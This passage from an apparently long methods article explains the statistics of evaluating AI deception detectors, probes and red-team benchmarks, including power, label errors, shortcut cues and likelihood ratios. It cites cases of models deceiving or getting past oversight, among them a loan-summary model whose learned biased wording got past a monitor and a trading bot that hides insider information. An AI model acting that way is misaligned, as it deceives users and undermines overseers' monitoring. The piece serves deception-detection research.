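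If a second detector also caught all ten deceptive transcripts in the running example, the two could still disagree on as many as 26% of deceptive transcripts overall, and their detection rates could differ by as much. A company would need much stronger evidence than that to replace an expensive monitor with a cheap one.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Low power also makes significant results likely to overstate the true difference. In a small test, only a large observed difference can be significant, so significant results mostly come from tests in which chance inflated the difference.

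Suppose many teams compare a detector that catches 90% of deceptive transcripts with one that catches 70%, using ten transcripts per detector. Fisher's exact test finds a significant difference only if one detector catches at least five more transcripts than the other. Among the few teams that get a significant result, the average observed difference is 55 percentage points, although the true difference is 20. With 62 transcripts per detector, the average significant difference is about 22 points.

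The same happens when a study compares one detector with chance. In the earlier example of an auditor who labels ten models and is right 70% of the time, a score had to be at least nine out of ten to be significant. If only significant scores appeared in print, the average published accuracy would be 92%.

Researchers can avoid this bias by reporting every comparison they planned, whether or not it is significant. Those planning a larger follow-up to a striking small study should expect a smaller difference, and they shouldn't use the published difference to choose the sample size.

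### Planning the number of sources

All these formulas assume independent cases, so a plan also has to specify how many sources the cases come from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision an evaluation loses when its problems come from fewer sources. Qiu estimated the intra-cluster correlation ρ from pilot data, used the design effect to predict the spread of scores, and measured the actual spread over repeated random draws from other data.

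One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and changed the number of templates:

| Templates | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval treats all 100 problems as independent, so its width hardly changed while the true spread more than tripled.

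In the pilot data, which came from 15 other questions, ρ was 0.74. The textbook design effect predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but in the held-out data it was 3.52 times as large. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template draws used much of the pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

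The correction applies to claims about the score on the whole pool. Most claims about deception detectors are about new templates. For these, Qiu recommends the textbook factor and would widen the ordinary interval 2.8 times.

Planning can require no new test runs if earlier results are available. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, and many developers have published their systems' results on each task. Results from ten systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

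Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, because predictions from six sources had errors ranging from −38% to +20%. AuditBench has 14 behaviours in total, so it would fall one short of that minimum. The maths test also used a single small model, and ρ can differ between models on the same benchmark. ρ could also be quite different for a probe or an auditing agent.

### When a test has little chance of finding anything

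Some planned tests can't succeed at any practical size. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies audits for benchmark contamination, where a model saw test questions during training. An audit compares the model's behaviour on the benchmark and on questions it has not seen. If the audit finds no evidence of contamination, the benchmark may be clean, or the audit may have had too little power.

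Let α be the share of questions the model saw, m the number of questions in the audit, and s a measure of how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions. (Technically, s² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of behaviour.) Shihab and colleagues prove that for any test,

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ √((1 + α²s²)ᵐ − 1)

When α × s × √m is close to zero, no test can do much better than raising alarms at random. If the model saw 5% of the questions and s is 1, an audit of 100 questions with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most 32% power with any method. If having seen a question doesn't affect the model's behaviour, s is zero and no number of questions is enough.

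An actual audit uses a particular score, such as how predictable the model finds each question's wording. The score's *efficacy*, e, is the difference between its averages on seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit needs about

m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. With an efficacy of 1, it takes about 620 questions to detect that a model saw 10% of a benchmark and 62,000 to detect that it saw 1%.

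This formula was too optimistic. Shihab and colleagues trained small open models on half of a text collection, so that they knew which items each model had seen. In the nine setups that passed their check for giveaway differences between the two halves, audits sized by the formula for 80% power achieved between 1% and 74%. The estimates of efficacy held up fairly well, so the more likely cause is the formula's normal approximation, which is poor for audits this small, some with only eight items. But they didn't isolate the cause.

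Simulation worked better than the formula. Shihab and colleagues drew many simulated audits from the pilot scores, ran the planned test on each, and looked for a size at which the test reliably reached 80% power. In eight of the nine setups, the recommended size gave between 79% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation procedure returned no recommendation, while the formula gave a size of 22 items, which had only 1% power. Anyone with pilot scores from a deception detector could plan a test in the same way.

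They also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the share of questions a model has seen. The limit requires few assumptions but a lot of data. With 512 items, it was zero in every setup tested, and certifying a share of 10% to 20% would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each comparison group. Both the planning and the limit also require matched examples, some that the model is known to have seen and some that it is known not to have seen, which outside auditors of a closed model usually lack.

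### When more cases are not available

If training another model organism or writing another realistic scenario is too expensive, researchers can try to get more information from the cases they have, starting by running every detector on all of them.

They can also *stratify*, or divide the cases into groups, such as easy and hard, and fix each group's share of the result. The score then doesn't depend on how many hard cases happened to be in the sample. On SWE-bench, Qiu grouped the tasks by difficulty after drawing them and weighted each group by its share of the benchmark. The standard deviation fell to about 5.5 points, from 7.1 for 40 random tasks and 9.0 for 40 tasks from two projects.

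Recording a detector's scores preserves information that is lost when only its verdicts are kept. If scores are bell-shaped, splitting them into "high" and "low" at the median makes it harder to detect a small shift in the average, by about as much as discarding 36% of the cases. A monitor that rates suspicion from 0 to 100 is therefore more useful in a small study than one that gives only a yes or no, provided it uses the whole scale.

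Small studies can be pooled if they publish their counts. If two teams compare the same two detectors and each finds three discordant cases, all favouring the same detector, neither result is significant (p = 0.25). Pooling the six cases gives p = 0.031. The pool has to include every comparable study, not only those with encouraging results. If performance varies from study to study, the number of studies limits what the pool can show about new settings.

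The last option is to narrow the claim. Ten answers sampled from two scenarios count as two cases for a claim about deception in general, but they can count as ten for a claim about those two scenarios.

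## Checking for errors that the interval leaves out

The intervals so far account only for the error that comes from testing a finished detector on a random sample of cases from one source. They leave out errors from choosing the detector because it did well on the test, luck in training, wrong labels, and test cases that are easier than real ones. Each of these errors needs its own check.

### Choosing the best probe on the test set

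A language model has dozens of layers, and researchers can train a probe on any of them. Suppose they train one on each of 40 layers, run all 40 on the same ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts, and report the highest AUROC. If none of the probes can detect deception, each AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋)) = √(21 / 1,200) = 0.13

If 40 probes detect nothing and their AUROC estimates are independent draws from a bell curve centered on 0.5, the highest estimate would on average be 2.16 standard errors above 0.5, or about 0.79. The logit interval for that probe would run from 0.52 to 0.93, which wrongly excludes 0.5.

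The table gives the average AUROC of the best probe when all the probes are useless and their scores are independent:

| Probes tried | 10 cases per class | 50 cases per class | 100 cases per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) also shows that selection-induced bias grows with the number of candidates. However, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) concludes that the bias is mainly a problem in small samples.

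Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so 40 layers give fewer than 40 independent chances of a high score by luck. If the AUROCs of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the highest AUROC would average 0.63 with ten cases per class, because only the noise that the layers don't share can raise one layer's AUROC above another's.

Choosing the layer on data other than the test set avoids this bias. Bajwa and Poesio did so by comparing all 32 layers with cross-validation on their training set. The highest score among their five probes on any one test set is still slightly inflated, because it is picked from results on that same test set.

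When there is too little data to set some aside, researchers can use *nested cross-validation*. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it for a probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. There were 444 programming tasks, and the procedure was to

1. set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing
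2. choose the layer and the probe's settings by cross-validation within the other 80%
3. retrain the chosen probe on that 80% and test it once on the 20%
4. repeat all this with 50 random splits and average the results.

The average AUROC across the 50 splits was 0.881. The best layer varied between splits (layer 30 in 16 of them and layer 29 in 13), so 0.881 describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one probe. Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 is too narrow for a claim about new tasks, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. The Hanley-McNeil approximation gives a wider interval of roughly ±0.03.

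Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested nested cross-validation on random data in which the two classes didn't differ. Choosing settings by their cross-validation error made that error an underestimate, and nesting largely removed the bias. But nesting corrects only for choices made inside the loop. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* found that reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants produced considerable bias. It warns that nesting is hard to extend from a method's settings to the choice of method itself. If researchers try several kinds of probe and drop the failures, using nesting to choose the layer won't correct for that.

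Selection doesn't always inflate the score much. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested cross-validation. This is a weak test of selection, since the ordinary score came from one fixed setting, not the best of many. Still, chance can raise the selected score only a little when the candidates are nearly equal and the dataset is large.

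For deception probes, the choice of training prompt matters more than the choice of layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to distinguish a model's activations under an honest instruction from those under a deceptive one. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained 2.7%. Across ten test datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and a single probe chosen on separate validation cases averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

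Some of the extra gain is luck, and some may be real, because different probes may suit different kinds of deception. To check, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best of 16 probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, but luck also affects which one comes first. On the least stable dataset, the correlation between the rankings on the two halves was only 0.20.

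### Training the detector again

Even a detector that wasn't picked from several candidates comes from a single training run. Resampling the test cases keeps the trained detector fixed, so it can't show how much the result would change with another random seed or training sample. The ordinary interval is enough for someone who plans to use this exact detector, but someone recommending a training method also has to include the variation between training runs.

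The two sources of error combine like independent standard errors. With 100 cases per class and an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error from the test cases is 0.023. If retraining changes the AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total standard error is √(0.023² + 0.05²) = 0.055, which makes the interval more than twice as wide as one based on the test cases alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds a term for retraining variation to its bootstrap intervals. For models trained only once, it uses the variation measured on similar models trained several times.

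A standard deviation of 0.05 is plausible when the test differs from the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one probe's score had a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.10 on a single dataset from a different task, and 0.05 when the score was averaged over three datasets. This score measures how well the probe ranks a model's answers by reliability, and is not an AUROC. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 comments. The probes' directions in the model's activation space had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions. Many different directions can classify the same data equally well, so two probes with similar test scores may still disagree on new data.

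Model organisms trained the same way can also differ. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model, trained on the same data with different seeds, had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. An audit of one copy is therefore weak evidence of how detectable the others would be.

Rebuilding a detector can also expose mistakes in the original. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented a well-known deception probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published the probe in 2025, had reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. After correcting this, Cooney and colleagues measured a detection rate of 73.2%.

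### How much circuits change when the data change

The most systematic study of this kind of instability, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), concerns explanations of models rather than detectors. The explanations it studies are *circuits*, small parts of a neural network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit by estimating how much each connection matters on a set of example inputs, then keeping the most important connections. The paper argues that such a circuit is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report how much it varies.

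The researchers used three small language models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and repeated the whole circuit search on every sample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, about what two circuits of 20 connections each would have if they shared 14.

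Circuits found on newly generated datasets overlapped more, with an average index of 0.790, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. Oddly, new data changed the circuits less than resampled data did. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the inputs and repeats others, so the bootstrap may exaggerate the instability somewhat.

The search settings mattered even more. On one task, two reasonable settings on the same data gave circuits of nine and six connections with only one in common, a Jaccard index of 0.071. Performance scores didn't reveal the problem on another task, where six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, even though some of those circuits had little in common.

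Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They studied one family of search methods on simple tasks, so these numbers may not apply to other methods. Researchers can run the same check on probes by resampling the training data, repeating every step including the choice of layer, and measuring how much the test score and the individual verdicts change.

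### Why clear examples of deception are hard to find

All the rates so far depend on researchers knowing which transcripts are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers know this. They worry most about *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Both are uncertain for a language model, whereas researchers can at least assume that an animal wants food or safety.

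It can be hard to tell a model's strategy from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether it was concealing its reasons or had simply acquired a habit of harsher wording.

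Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture. MASK's rules would label this dishonest. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot and hides insider information from its boss.

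A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be mislabelling a sincere mistake. Another model, Gemma, gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses after the user mentioned building a bioweapon, but then explained that the answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

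Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and find all of them useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down would count as honest |
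| Train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | The training may produce a habit instead of a belief |
| Study deception that occurs naturally | Natural cases have even more possible explanations |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic ones | This may work, but nobody can test it without strategic cases |

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. To improve on these, they trained 13 new ones that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some, for example, believed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French. These signs are better evidence of a belief than a trained denial alone, but stating the belief in the reasoning favours detectors that read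 the reasoning. One such monitor had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate) of 0.82, which Cooney and colleagues attribute partly to how they had verified the beliefs.

### What wrong labels do to the rates

Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags 5% of honest ones. Researchers test it on 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but 20 of them are really honest role-play. If the detector flags those 20 at the same 5% rate as other honest transcripts, it will flag 72 of the 80 deceptive transcripts and one of the 20 honest ones, for a measured detection rate of 73%. The Wilson interval runs from 64% to 81%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. Testing more transcripts with the same share of wrong labels would narrow the interval but keep it centred near 73%.

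Label errors can also make a detector seem better than it is. A detector that responds to role-play rather than deception might flag all 20 mislabelled transcripts and only 48 of the 80 deceptive ones. Its measured detection rate would then be 68%, although its true rate is 60%.

The usual check is to have someone else relabel a random sample without seeing the detector's scores. In the first case, if they found errors in 10 of 50 positives, the error rate would be 20%, with an exact interval from 10% to 34%. Correcting the measured 73% for that range would put the true detection rate between 81% and 100%, before allowing for sampling error in the 73%. The correction also assumes that the detector treats mislabelled transcripts like other honest ones.

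High agreement between labellers doesn't guarantee good labels. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) checked DeceptionBench, whose labels had a reported 97.1% agreement with humans. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed to be deceptive. In one scenario, a client asks for help presenting a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The grader is given the fact that the donation never happened, but the prompt leaves this out.

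In the running example, wrong labels would make the perfect score suspicious. If each of the ten deceptive labels had a 10% chance of being wrong, a flawless deception detector would flag all ten only 35% of the time, while a detector that responds to the same cues as the labellers would flag all ten every time.

### Easy negatives and giveaway wording

Correct labels aren't enough if something else in the transcript gives the label away. Many researchers get positives by instructing a model to lie and negatives by instructing it to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" are then the same label:

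agreement = ½ × ((1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction)

If the model always obeys, the agreement is 100%, and no number of such transcripts can show whether a probe detects lies or instructions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, broke this link. They had models answer factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone gave away the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. The AUROCs of four earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

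| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Bürger, true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Cundy, honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The four probes had similar scores when the prompt revealed the label, but two did worse than chance when it didn't. Using the same prompt for true and false answers also makes the true answer less likely and means that it disobeys the instruction, so a probe that responds to obedience would rank the answers backwards. In a separate test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Eight of the nine earlier probes in the results scored below 0.5 on that test, and the ninth had ranked true and false answers backwards on other tests.

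The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to avoid these shortcuts scored 0.976 with the shared prompt. But passing their tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for specific shortcuts and still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt. Their labels are also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claims as lies, but Smith and colleagues would call many of those cases ambiguous.

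Easy negatives can also make a detector's false-alarm rate look too low. Gupta and colleagues ran two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on harmless falsehoods, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a line. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these, but at most 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive text. If jokes and fiction make up 5% of traffic, and a detector flags 90% of them and 2% of ordinary chats, its overall false-alarm rate is 6.4%. A test on ordinary chats alone would put the rate near 2%, with a narrow interval. The healthy volunteers in the sepsis study were also easy negatives.

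A good check is to measure how well the suspected shortcut predicts the label by itself. Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicted whether the code would work, with an AUROC of 0.657. The probe still scored 0.842, down from 0.881, after the part of the activations that varied linearly with length was removed. For deception detection, researchers can train a simple classifier on the instructions alone, or on word counts. They can also match each positive with a negative on the same topic and in the same style, and add honest transcripts that look deceptive, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

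### What a narrow test can still do

Despite these problems, a small, artificial test can still rule a detector out. If a detector catches only three of ten deceptive transcripts, the upper end of the exact interval is 65%, so the detector fails a requirement of 80%. Selection on the test set, giveaway wording and easy negatives usually make a detector look better than it is, so failing despite them is strong evidence against it. Wrong labels are the exception, because they can make a good detector fail. A failure also counts only against claims about the kind of deception tested, since a detector of strategic deception might miss simple, habitual falsehoods.

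Researchers can also use a narrow test to rank candidate detectors. Cooney and colleagues recommend their set of prompted lies mainly for this purpose, since some of its labels may be wrong. Ranking works if the test's flaws affect all the candidates about equally, which isn't guaranteed. On the prompted lies, Goldowsky-Dill's probe and a classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions both had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85, ahead of Cooney and colleagues' own probe at 0.81. On Cooney and colleagues' trained model organisms, the first two fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the Cooney probe scored highest, at 0.65. The two probes had the same AUROC on the model organisms, 0.75, so part of the reversal came from badly placed thresholds.

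How much this matters depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they can help auditors decide where to look. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies can still help auditors decide where to look, as long as they follow up its alarms with other evidence.

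## Turning a result into strength of evidence

How seriously an auditor should take an alarm depends on how likely deception seemed beforehand and on how much more often the detector flags deceptive transcripts than honest ones. Bayes' theorem combines the two, and the same arithmetic works for a whole study or for an audit that finds nothing.

### Odds before and after a test

The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update the odds, multiply:

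posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) gives an example from lung medicine. Of 148 people with obstructive airway disease, 42 had smoked heavily (at least a pack a day for 40 years, or the equivalent). Of 144 people without the disease, only two had. The likelihood ratio is 28.4% divided by 1.4%, or 20.4. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of the disease and then learns that the patient smoked this much, the odds rise from 0.11 to 2.27, which is a probability of 69%.

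Deeks and Altman count a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. On the scale in *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a ratio of 5 to 10 shifts the probability moderately and a ratio of 2 to 5 shifts it a little.

The 20.4 is uncertain because it depends on just two healthy people who smoked heavily. Its 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 82.8, so the patient's probability of disease could be from 36% to 90%.

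Two hypotheses about a detector's results are easy to confuse. One is that the detector is good, and the evidence for it is the whole study. The other is that a particular transcript is deceptive, and the evidence for it is one alarm. If a detector catches ten deceptive transcripts out of ten, that is very strong evidence that it catches deception more often than coin-flipping would, but it guarantees little about whether the next alarm will be correct.

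### How strongly ten catches support the detector

A perfect detector is certain to catch all ten deceptive transcripts. One with a true detection rate of 90% does so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the result is 2.9 times as probable for the perfect detector. The table compares a true rate of 100% with several rivals:

| Rival true rate | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
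| 50% | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |
| 80% | 9.3 | about 70,000 | about 5 billion |
| 90% | 2.9 | 194 | about 38,000 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 13 | 169 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on which rival hypothesis the result is compared with. A paper that compares its detector only with chance uses the hypothesis that is easiest to beat.

A single miss would also refute a true rate of exactly 100%, and a rate of 99% is more realistic. Ten catches out of ten favour 99% over 90% by a factor of 2.6, while nine out of ten favour 90% over 99% by a factor of 4.2.

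People usually want to know whether the detection rate is above some minimum, such as 90%, rather than whether it has one exact value. The likelihood ratio then also depends on which rates are plausible on each side of the minimum. Suppose all rates from 0% to 90% are equally plausible for a bad detector, and all rates from 90% to 100% for a good one. Ten catches out of ten then favour "good" by a factor of 20. The factor is this large partly because many of those bad detectors have very low rates, which makes them easy to rule out. If bad detectors have rates between 70% and 90%, the factor is only 4.7.

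If a reader believes that one new detector in ten is good, the first factor raises the probability that this one is good to 69%, and the second to 34%. Two reasonable readers can therefore disagree about whether the detector is probably good, even if they agree on the data and the prior odds.

### What a single alarm is worth

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the running example, this is 100% divided by 0%, which is infinite. If we took that ratio literally, one alarm would prove that a transcript is deceptive, however rare deception is.

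The same problem is common in genetics. In *The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation*, a study of software that predicts which gene variants are harmful, 37% of the tests raised no false alarms, so the usual intervals for the likelihood ratio didn't work. The researchers instead simulated new samples, using the true specificity that would give a test a 50% chance of raising no false alarms. In the running example, this kind of simulation gives a lower limit of about 3.3. That limit isn't guaranteed, because a detector with a lower true specificity could also have raised no false alarms.

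A safer method combines the exact limits for the two rates. The detection rate is at least 69.2% and the false-alarm rate at most 30.8%, so an alarm multiplies the odds by at least 69.2/30.8, or 2.2. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

| Cases per class, all correct | Lowest detection rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Guaranteed likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with uniform priors |
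| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.9 | 6 |
| 10 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 2.2 | 11 |
| 20 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 4.9 | 21 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 13 | 51 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 27 | 101 |

A perfect result on five cases per class doesn't even guarantee that an alarm is evidence of deception. The lower bound on the likelihood ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases and passes 10 at 39 per class.

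The last column assumes that every detection rate and every false-alarm rate was equally likely before the test. After a perfect result on ten cases of each kind, the detector has an 11 in 12 chance of flagging the next deceptive transcript and a 1 in 12 chance of flagging the next honest one, a ratio of 11. That ratio is a reasonable best guess for someone who accepts this prior, while 2.2 is a lower bound that needs no prior.

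Geneticists often grade evidence by the lower confidence limit of the likelihood ratio. *Quantitative thresholds for variant enrichment in 13,845 cases* uses the lower 95% limit to decide how much a finding counts towards calling a gene variant harmful. The standard thresholds, which assume a prior probability of 10%, are 2.08 for "supporting" evidence, 4.33 for "moderate", 18.7 for "strong" and 350 for "very strong". By those thresholds, an alarm in the running example is only supporting evidence. Strong evidence would require a perfect result on 71 cases per class, and very strong evidence would require one on 1,293.

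Extra honest transcripts raise the bound much faster than extra deceptive ones. If every transcript is classified correctly, the bound is 188 with ten deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, but only 3.2 with 1,000 deceptive and ten honest ones. To get the bound, we divide by the upper limit on the false-alarm rate, which keeps shrinking as honest transcripts are added. Extra deceptive transcripts help less because the detection rate can't rise above 100%.

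What an auditor should believe after an alarm still depends on the base rate:

| Deceptive transcripts beforehand | After an alarm, ratio 2.2 | After an alarm, ratio 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 75% |
| 1 in 2 | 69% | 96% |

Several alarms can provide stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the detector's errors on them are independent. If a probe flags five paraphrases of one transcript, multiplying five ratios of 2.2 gives more than 50, although the auditor may have little more evidence than after the first alarm.

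How strongly an alarm counts as evidence also depends on the score that triggered it. In Deeks and Altman's example, treating everyone with at least 20 pack-years of smoking as positive would give a likelihood ratio of 2.5. But that group combines people with 40 or more pack-years, whose ratio is 20.4, with people between 20 and 40, whose ratio is 1.01. Similarly, an alarm just above a probe's threshold may be much weaker evidence than the average alarm, though a test with ten cases per class is far too small to measure the difference.

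### When a red-team evaluation finds no harm

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model do something harmful. Often they find nothing and cite this as evidence that the model is safe. Kaur calculates how strong that evidence is by comparing two hypotheses. One is that the risk is elevated, with a harm rate of p per prompt. The other is that the risk is acceptable, with a harm rate of rp, where r is usually a half. For n independent prompts without any harm, the likelihood ratio is

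((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

A ratio below 1 favours acceptable risk. Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the most that any single result could multiply or divide the odds, given a limit on how many prompts the testers can run. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, a result with no harm is the strongest possible evidence of safety, and rescoring or summarising that result cannot make it stronger.

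AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how a clean result and a result with exactly one harmful output would change the odds of elevated risk:

| Harm rates compared | Odds multiplied by, no harm | Odds multiplied by, one harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
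| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by about 14. Someone who started with a 50% probability of elevated risk would end at 7%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, they would end at 44%, because a risky model would probably also pass.

In the last column of the top two rows, a single harmful output counts as evidence of *safety*. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three, so a single one fits the lower rate better. Even three harmful outputs would fit the lower rate better.

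One harmful output becomes stronger evidence than a clean result when the harm rate falls below about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For AdvBench this is 0.13%. At twice that rate, one harmful output is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it is evidence for the safer hypothesis. This applies to how *often* a model does harm. Kaur notes that if the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, one reproducible example nearly settles it and a clean result shows almost nothing.

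### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks. If a harm occurs on about 1% of prompts, 458 prompts without harm are enough to cut the odds of elevated risk by a factor of ten, and AdvBench is larger than that. The same reduction takes 4,602 prompts for a harm rate of 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, finding no harm can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For those, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

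Comparing two models takes more prompts than this. Kaur simulated how often eight test suites would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This detection rate, or power, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, with 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,680 prompts per model. For harms that occur on 8% of prompts, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving of the rate.

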